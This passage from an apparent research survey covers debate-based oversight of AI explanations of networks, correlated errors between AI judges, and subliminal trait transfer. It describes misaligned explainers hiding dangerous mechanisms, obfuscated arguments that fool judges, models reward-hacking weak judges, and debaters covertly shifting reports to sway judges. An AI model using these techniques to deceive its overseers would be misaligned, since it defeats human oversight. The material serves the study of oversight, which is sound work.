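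### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Training on this game should reward honesty if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as a hypothesis that researchers have to test in each setting.

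Their example of counting prime numbers shows why it might be true. Suppose an AI claims to know how many primes there are below 2^30 (about a billion). The judge cannot count them, so the AI also has to state the number of primes in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the critic points to it. The AI then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In every round, the liar had to defend a false statement and the critic only had to find one false half.

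Irving and colleagues also measure in theory how much a second AI adds. A judge who checks evidence from a single AI can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

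In the network with a hidden branch, the explainer might claim that a group of inactive components handles an obsolete file format. The critic might reply that one of these components compares the input with a stored number and, if they match, activates components that reveal a password. The judge can settle the dispute without searching for the branch, by forcing the comparison to succeed.

### Obfuscated arguments

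*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested the idea with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. To ensure this, the researchers accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easier physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters could at first evade questions, or use ambiguous words and choose the most convenient meaning later. To stop this, the researchers required debaters to make explicit claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time. Debaters could also cross-examine a copy of their opponent that had not seen how the debate continued, so an opponent who shifted position would contradict the copy. Because the debaters were human, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.

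A dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains a fatal error that an honest opponent cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, the number from the earlier trigger example, has any prime factors. The honest debater applies a quick test that shows it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

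They doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But they believe they can construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, including problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They found no reliable way to distinguish these from honest arguments. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

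They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither debater knows which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

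Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a debate only when a random search of the argument would find an error if there were one. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions could not be justified this way, and they had no solution.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be true, and one is false. A critic who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the critic must check 950 steps, which is almost as much work as checking the whole argument.

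The critic could instead say how likely each step is to be true. Since one step in 1,000 is false, an honest critic would say 99.9% for each. If errors were independent, the probability that the whole argument holds would be only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. But no single step looks wrong, and for any step the judge examines, the explainer says 100% and the critic says 99.9%. Few judges can tell which of those is right. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.995% sure of each step.

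An honest argument can look the same. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest critic insists there is an error. The judge hears the same two positions and will almost certainly see the same thing when checking a step. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound, finding no error in ten random steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%.

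A robust argument is much easier to check. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to be wrong, then whenever it is wrong, a random sample of 30 steps has about a 96% chance of including a false one.

### Long explanations of networks

An explanation of a network might consist of 1,000 claims, each about what one component does, followed by the conclusion that the network contains no dangerous mechanism. That conclusion may be false even if every claim the second AI checks is correct. The error could lie in how the components combine, because two of them may be harmless separately but dangerous when both are active. Or the explainer may have chosen true claims that leave out the dangerous component.

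Under Barnes and Christiano's rule for arguments of this kind, a debater may also dispute whether the opponent's claims support the conclusion. The explainer then has to defend a further claim, that nothing else in the network could cause harm. It can divide this claim as in the example of the primes. A network with a million components has about 500 billion pairs of them, and 39 halvings reduce the dispute to a single pair. A critic can therefore lead the judge to a dangerous pair in 39 rounds, but it has to find out which pair that is first, because guessing in each round would give it only about one chance in 500 billion.

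### An explainer that knows what it is hiding

The analogy with obfuscated arguments is imperfect because neither debater in the original problem knows where the error is, while a misaligned explainer may know exactly what it left out.

An explainer's knowledge of where its explanation is wrong can help the judge. A critic that is as capable as the explainer and has the same access to the network may find the hidden branch from the same evidence. The explainer also has to hide what it knows when questioned. The judge can copy an AI explainer, unlike a person, and ask each copy about a different part of the network without showing it the rest of the debate. The copies would have to give consistent answers while all hiding the same branch. An explainer that doesn't know where its error is has no such knowledge to reveal.

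But knowledge can also help the explainer. An explainer that knows where the error is can arrange the argument so that the false step falls where the critic's methods are weakest, while one that doesn't know has to spread suspicion evenly over many steps. The explainer may also have information that the critic cannot recover from the network, such as the secret key to one of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier. An honest critic then has to search at random, and in the 1,000-step case each step it picks has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A critic that shares the explainer's blind spots won't raise the objection. How much the critic knows compared with the explainer therefore matters more than whether the explainer knows what it is hiding.

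### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to require the explainer to write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets two goals for a debate. The honest side should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the argument is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the basic procedure:

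1. The explainer writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. The critic points to one step that it considers false.
3. The judge checks this step. The explainer loses if the step is false and wins if it is true.

In the 1,000-step case, the critic checks all 1,000 steps itself and the judge checks only one. The explainer can't hide the error from the critic, because every step is in a form that the critic can evaluate. The method also works with a judge whose answers to the same question vary. In that case, the explainer predicts how likely the judge is to give each answer. The critic can challenge a prediction, and the judge tests it by answering the same question several times. The researchers verified their main theorem for this case in Lean, a proof checker.

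The complete argument may be too long to write. An AI may use patterns it learned in training to reach a conclusion quickly, but an argument that people can check takes far more steps. Suppose the AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a person, so the complete argument has a million steps. The explainer could instead write out its own 1,000 steps and expand only the one the critic challenges, for a total of 2,000. But the critic has to choose a step before seeing its justification. If neither side can evaluate the unexpanded steps, the obfuscated-arguments problem returns.

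A single run of a network is a long but finite list of calculations, so doubly-efficient debate could settle what the network does on a given input. But the claim that no input triggers a dangerous mechanism covers far too many runs to list. A complete argument for that claim would have to resemble a compact proof, and nobody has a useful one for a large language model.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also considers letting the critic test whether the explainer can answer the questions it claims to have answered. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the explainer whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The critic knows the answer, so it can expose a false claim of ability. This works only if the critic can create questions with known answers that look like the real ones. It fails for some puzzles based on cryptographic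 hashes, including the one in Hilton's hash trigger, because nobody can efficiently produce even one solved example.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. The critic, which they call the estimator, doesn't have to find the error. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and the explainer, or prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong. A debate has the following moves:

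1. The prover answers the main question with yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with this probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. The estimator assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to them.
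4. A program draws one combination and works out what it implies for the current claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from the second move. After d rounds of splitting, the judge answers the remaining subclaim directly, and the final reward depends on that answer.

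The maximum reward grows by a factor ρ (rho) each time. With three rounds and ρ = 4, the successive maximums are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The judge's answer therefore counts most, and an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when that answer exposes a bad estimate.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover must challenge one of these estimates, but the subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate's error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover receives very little reward, and the estimator's verdict on the main claim stands. In ordinary debate, the critic would have lost for failing to find the false subclaim.

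The main theorem has two parts. The completeness part concerns an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and whose way of splitting claims is "stable", a condition explained below. If each of these holds on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them the prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. The soundness part says that for every prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to

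P(prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. One that answers half of the questions incorrectly earns at most half of that, plus η. A developer who trains the prover to earn as much as possible therefore pushes it towards correct answers.

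The estimator in the theorem can consult the prover's strategy while it calculates. In principle, this deals with a prover that knows where its error is. That knowledge can help the prover only if it affects which estimates the prover challenges, and those choices then reveal information that the estimator can use. A real critic would need similar access to the explainer.

The theorem has practical limits. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only when each claim has few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that needs the correct answers. Nobody can run that procedure on hard questions, so training has to find such an estimator another way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions,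 which makes it more useful to a developer who trains on thousands of debates than to a judge who has to decide about one explanation.

### The stability assumption

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if it limits how much errors about the subclaims can affect the answer to the claim. Suppose random errors change the true answers to the subclaims, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Under ρ-stability, the combined answer is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked.

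Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning this majority would take errors in a quarter of the supportive studies, which is a sixth of all the studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supportive study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority is always wrong, so ρ = 4. In the 1,000-step argument, one false step is enough to make the conclusion wrong. If that step is chosen at random, each step is wrong with probability 1/1,000 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ = 1,000.

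An estimator could exploit this against an honest prover. It can assume that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. It then rejects a true conclusion completely while being only 0.1 percentage points wrong about any step, and the prover would gain almost nothing by exposing such a small error. If the argument is stable, the estimator has to be badly wrong about at least one step to reject the conclusion, which gives the prover a large error to expose.

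The definition of stability in the first version of the paper made its main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 revision fixed the error. The theorem assumes stability only to ensure that an honest prover can win. A prover with an unstable argument loses on average whether the argument is right or wrong, because the procedure cannot distinguish the two cases.

### A simpler procedure and its limit

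*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. The explainer splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the explainer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats until the judge can check a subclaim directly.

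If the original claim is false, a debate with d rounds exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the explainer. The guarantee applies to each question, which makes it more useful for judging a single explanation. The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false, so an explainer gains no advantage from knowing where its error is.

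The 1,000-step argument is still as hard as before. If the explainer presents all the steps in one round, ρ is 1,000 and a debate finds the error with probability 0.1%. If it splits the argument in half ten times, ρ is 2 in each round and the probability is 1/2^10, which is also about 0.1%. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do much better if the judge's opinions are a black box, meaning that they can be learned only by asking. To reach a verdict that is right 95% of the time, the critic and judge would together have to check at least 900 of the 1,000 steps. Doubly-efficient debate fits this result because it saves the judge's time by having the critic check every step.

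A similar limit applies without a critic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They describe procedures in which the judge questions a single AI that may be dishonest. One version works when the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the judgements behind it, and the judge has to make roughly 1 divided by that share of judgements. That is on the order of ten judgements for an argument that survives errors in 10% of its steps, and 1,000 for one that a single error in 1,000 steps can overturn.

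### Whether explanations of networks are stable

Stability depends on what the explanation is meant to show. An explainer might claim that a network usually takes its answers from the document in its prompt rather than from memory. Many components and experiments could support this claim, and it could still be true despite several errors. But the claim that a network contains no dangerous mechanism is true only if every part of the network is harmless, alone and in combination. One false subclaim reverses the conclusion, so ρ is as large as the number of subclaims. This is the kind of explanation a judge most needs, and it is the least stable. Prover-estimator debate would protect the judge from a false explanation of this kind, but it would also reject an honest explanation of a safe network.

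The explainer could add redundancy, for example by running 99 investigations with different methods. If all of them find nothing and the judge accepts the majority's conclusion, that conclusion is wrong only if at least 50 of them are wrong, so ρ is only about 2. But the explainer then has to defend the claim that each investigation would have found a dangerous mechanism anywhere in the network. That claim again depends on every part of the network, so each investigation needs its own long chain of claims. If all 99 investigations have the same gap, the critic can choose any of them but still has to find the gap.

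The theorems also require a rule for combining subclaims that gives the right answer whenever the subclaims are answered correctly. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that a rule does this. An explanation that omits a hidden branch fails this requirement, because all its claims may be true while its conclusion is false. To meet the requirement, the explainer would have to add the subclaim that nothing outside the explanation matters, and the whole argument would then depend on that subclaim.

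Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider only questions for which both possible answers have a checkable argument of manageable length. A trigger is itself such an argument that a network has one, but there may be no short argument that a network has none. ARC's advice strings are an attempt to provide one, so debate would still need something like them.

The limit that Li and colleagues proved applies to judgements from a black box, but here the judge has the advantage of being able to inspect the network's weights. Many claims about a network are purely mathematical, and people are needed mainly to decide which outputs count as harmful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. It does not matter how fragile a proof is if a program checks every step. The explainer would still have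 to find the proofs, and the compounding errors that made compact proofs too loose for large networks would be an obstacle here too.

### Experiments with AI debaters

Recent experiments, mostly on tasks with known answers, test whether debate helps a weaker judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style math problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver trained alone, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

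The critic also learned to cheat in early trials without a word limit. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that the limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle points. This would be a problem if the flaw lay in how hundreds of components combine. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

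*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference, so the judge seems to have gained mainly from a better-informed second opinion. In theory, debate should do more than this, because a step-by-step dispute should let a judge settle questions that it couldn't settle by comparing opinions.

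People may make better use of the arguments than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer produced no such improvement. Weaker language models gained little accuracy from debate in most settings and lost accuracy in some. Checking explanations on a large scale would probably require small models as judges, and they may not benefit from debate as people do.

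*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, using small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities remained close to 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and its rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve. A simpler explanation, suggested by the limitations they list, is that the models were small, the debates were shallow and the training did not directly reward coherent subclaims. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is mainly meant to solve.

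A debate that ends in the right verdict can still leave the explainer some freedom to influence the judge on other matters. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater who has to report probabilities accurately enough to survive a challenge. The debater can convey information unrelated to the question by shifting each report slightly within the permitted error, and the total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the critic look for persistent shifts over several rounds, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. A misaligned explainer could therefore win honestly on the question in dispute and still influence what the judge believes about the rest of the network.

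## When the explainer and the explained network fail together

A critic helps the judge only if it notices what the explainer misses or conceals, and the two may be too similar for the critic to do so. The explainer may also be too similar to the network it explains. Whatever made the network dangerous could then have made the explainer unreliable, so its reports would be least trustworthy when the network is dangerous, which is when the judge most needs them. Both problems are correlated failures, in which two systems fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would.

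### Where shared failures come from

Several links between two AI systems can make them fail together:

- They may have the same weights, because a network explains itself or because developers start the explainer as a copy of it.
- They may have a common ancestor. Developers adapt many models from one base model, and each of them inherits what the base model learned.
- They may have learned from the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping internet text as one possible reason why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar forecasting errors.
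- Their developers may have rewarded similar behaviour. Two models that learned to please human raters may both have learned to make bad news sound harmless.
- Developers may train them together. If a reassuring explanation raises the network's reward, training may make the network safer, or it may move the dangerous computation to a place that the explainer doesn't describe.

Using models from separate developers doesn't remove all of these links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways.

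Links between the explainer and the network can create a shared blind spot, where neither system recognises a certain kind of mechanism. They can also create a shared aim, which leads the explainer to withhold a mechanism it recognises. A judge can measure blind spots by testing the explainer on harmless mechanisms, since an explainer that overlooks rare triggers will probably overlook harmless ones too. The judge learns little about shared aims this way, because an explainer that protects the network would hide only the dangerous mechanism.

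An explainer and the network it explains may not share an aim, even if their weights are identical. If the explainer seeks reward, it would report flaws in a copy of itself when the judge rewarded finding a flaw more than giving a clean report. A scheming explainer would protect a network that shares its goal, regardless of the reward.

### How correlation weakens a second opinion

Suppose two explainers each miss a dangerous mechanism with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. (This ρ has nothing to do with the one in the debate theorems.) Record a miss as 1 and a success as 0. Each record has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance of the two is ρp(1 − p). The probability that both explainers miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

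P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each explainer misses the mechanism with probability p = 0.1, adding a second explainer reduces the chance of missing it from 10% to 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 6.4% when ρ = 0.6. Once the first explainer has missed the mechanism, the second also misses it with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is 64% at ρ = 0.6.

Adding more explainers soon stops helping if their opinions are correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics treats n opinions with pairwise correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at ρ = 0.6, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent explainers.

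An average correlation can also mislead. Two explainers might make unrelated mistakes about most of a network but both fail almost every time on a well-hidden trigger. A judge who measured ρ on typical mechanisms would then trust their agreement about the trigger too much.

### What a clean report is worth

A correlation between the explainer and the explained network does more damage, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the network contains a dangerous mechanism. A safe network gets a clean report 95% of the time. A dangerous network gets one 10% of the time if the explainer is honest, because honest explainers sometimes miss things, and 95% of the time if the explainer is misaligned.

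Let q be the probability that a dangerous network's explainer is misaligned. The chance that a dangerous network receives a clean report is then

c = 0.10(1 − q) + 0.95q

and by Bayes' rule the risk that remains after a clean report is

0.05c/(0.05c + 0.95 × 0.95)

| Chance that a dangerous network's explainer is misaligned | Chance of a clean report if the network is dangerous | Risk after a clean report |
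|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 53% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 78% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 95% | 5.0% |

A clean report reduces the risk from 5% to about 0.8% if q = 5%, but only to about 4.1% if q = 80%, so in the second case the judge learns very little from it.

The overall share of misaligned explainers doesn't alone determine q. Suppose 5% of explainers are misaligned and 5% of networks are dangerous. If the two are unrelated, q is 5%. If their correlation is 0.79, q is 80%, even though 95% of explainers are honest. A developer could therefore have an excellent average record with an explainer and still gain little from its clean reports.

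A second clean report from a copy of the explainer barely helps. At q = 80%, it reduces the risk from 4.14% to 4.05% if the copy is misaligned whenever the original is and their honest mistakes are independent.

Warnings lose less of their value as evidence than reassurances do. In the same example, a report that describes a dangerous mechanism raises the risk from 5% to about 19%, because a misaligned explainer has no reason to report danger in a network it is trying to protect. The judge can therefore take a warning from a closely related explainer seriously while giving its reassurance little weight.

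### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of correlated errors come from exam questions and text judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest such study, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, on average across pairs in the larger group. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. In the smaller group, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance.

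Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In the group of 71, agreement was 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when two models came from the same company. Some links between models can't be seen from outside. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

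Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such similarity does to AI judges. Their measure compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

The measure κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers. If two models agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.4.

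Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because similar models also tend to be more accurate, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

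Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

These measures show how similar two models' answers are, but the formula for two explainers needs the correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation for nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.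 When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right in 99.99% of the cases where they all agreed.

An "error" here means a disagreement with the majority of 100 people. Some of those majority labels are debatable, so part of the correlation may come from flawed labels. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different type of task, where judges choose the better of two AI answers.

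Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.24 across different models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling with 21 judge configurations, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

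*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports much higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are less worrying than they look, because sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so their errors would be correlated even if they shared no flaw.

None of these studies asked models to explain networks, so the figures are only a rough guide. If two explainers from different families each missed 10% of dangerous mechanisms, and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss the same 4.5%. The studies also measure blind spots, because the models had no reason to protect a wrong answer.

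### Traits that pass between related models

Research on subliminal learning gives some evidence about shared aims. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

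Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They also gave a theoretical reason. Under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, even irrelevant ones.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found that a common origin greatly strengthens the effect but is not necessary. They varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models, and counted a transfer when a student preferred the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student were the same model, transfer occurred in 97% of runs, and in those runs the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between different architectures, transfer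 occurred in 14% of runs and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

Larger models show the same gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on one million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models.

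In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a hidden trigger rather than a harmless fondness for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

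In both experiments, the teacher and student shared a base model. The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible continuations, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not estimate how common it is.

A developer could therefore give an explainer the explained network's aims by accident. Explainers often learn from text that another model wrote. For example, Anthropic's activation explainers start by imitating summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. Nothing indicates that these summaries passed on an unwanted trait, but a filter for suspicious words would not have caught one. A developer can limit the risk by training the explainer on text from a model outside the explainer's own family.

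### An explainer that trains together with its check

Anthropic's explainer is also closely related to the reconstructing network that checks it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both as copies of the explained network, then train them together. The training goal doesn't require readable text, but the explainer's starting point and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the text readable.

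Two networks that train together can develop a private code that misleads people. This may be why, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the explainer that started from false descriptions scored almost as well as the normal one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two related findings. Chalnev, who independently invented a similar explainer, used its descriptions to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A simpler method was better at classifying the same activations, so a description can single out an activation without describing its content well. Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructing network. The descriptions were still usable, but the loss of accuracy was equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Some of that loss may come from ordinary differences between the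 models, and the rest would come from a private code. A judge can use this swap as a check, since a reconstructing network that never trained with the explainer can't have developed a shared code with it.

Joint training can also remove information that an auditor wants. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed explainers for the open model Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. The explainers improved on every test during the first 100 steps. After that, they became worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at identifying the period of an old book, while the reconstruction score kept rising. Adding a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones improved accuracy, but the text became vague with long training.

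Even a good reconstruction of an activation doesn't show what the activation means. For example, an explainer might state that the network believes someone is testing it. Researchers check such statements by varying how realistic the prompts are and seeing whether the statement appears more or less often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation that only records that the text looks artificial would change in the same way.

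### When the network explains itself

Self-explanation is the extreme case, because the explainer and the explained network have the same weights, training and aims. If the network is misaligned, so is the explainer, which means q in the belief calculation is close to 100% for any danger that comes from the network's own aims. It can be lower for other dangers, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted and that serves none of the network's aims. The network might report such a backdoor if it could detect it.

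The argument for self-explanation is privileged access, meaning that a network may know things about itself that an outside observer cannot easily find out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer when one or two characteristics change, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

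(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the score is 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which is good evidence of privileged access.

Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the new answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and explained that it avoids taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

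However, the models had little to hide, and the new questions were so similar to the originals that they would almost never contain a trigger.

Self-explanations can also leave out influences that the network is able to report. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When they were told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, the rate was 21.8%, which was not a significant difference. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases.

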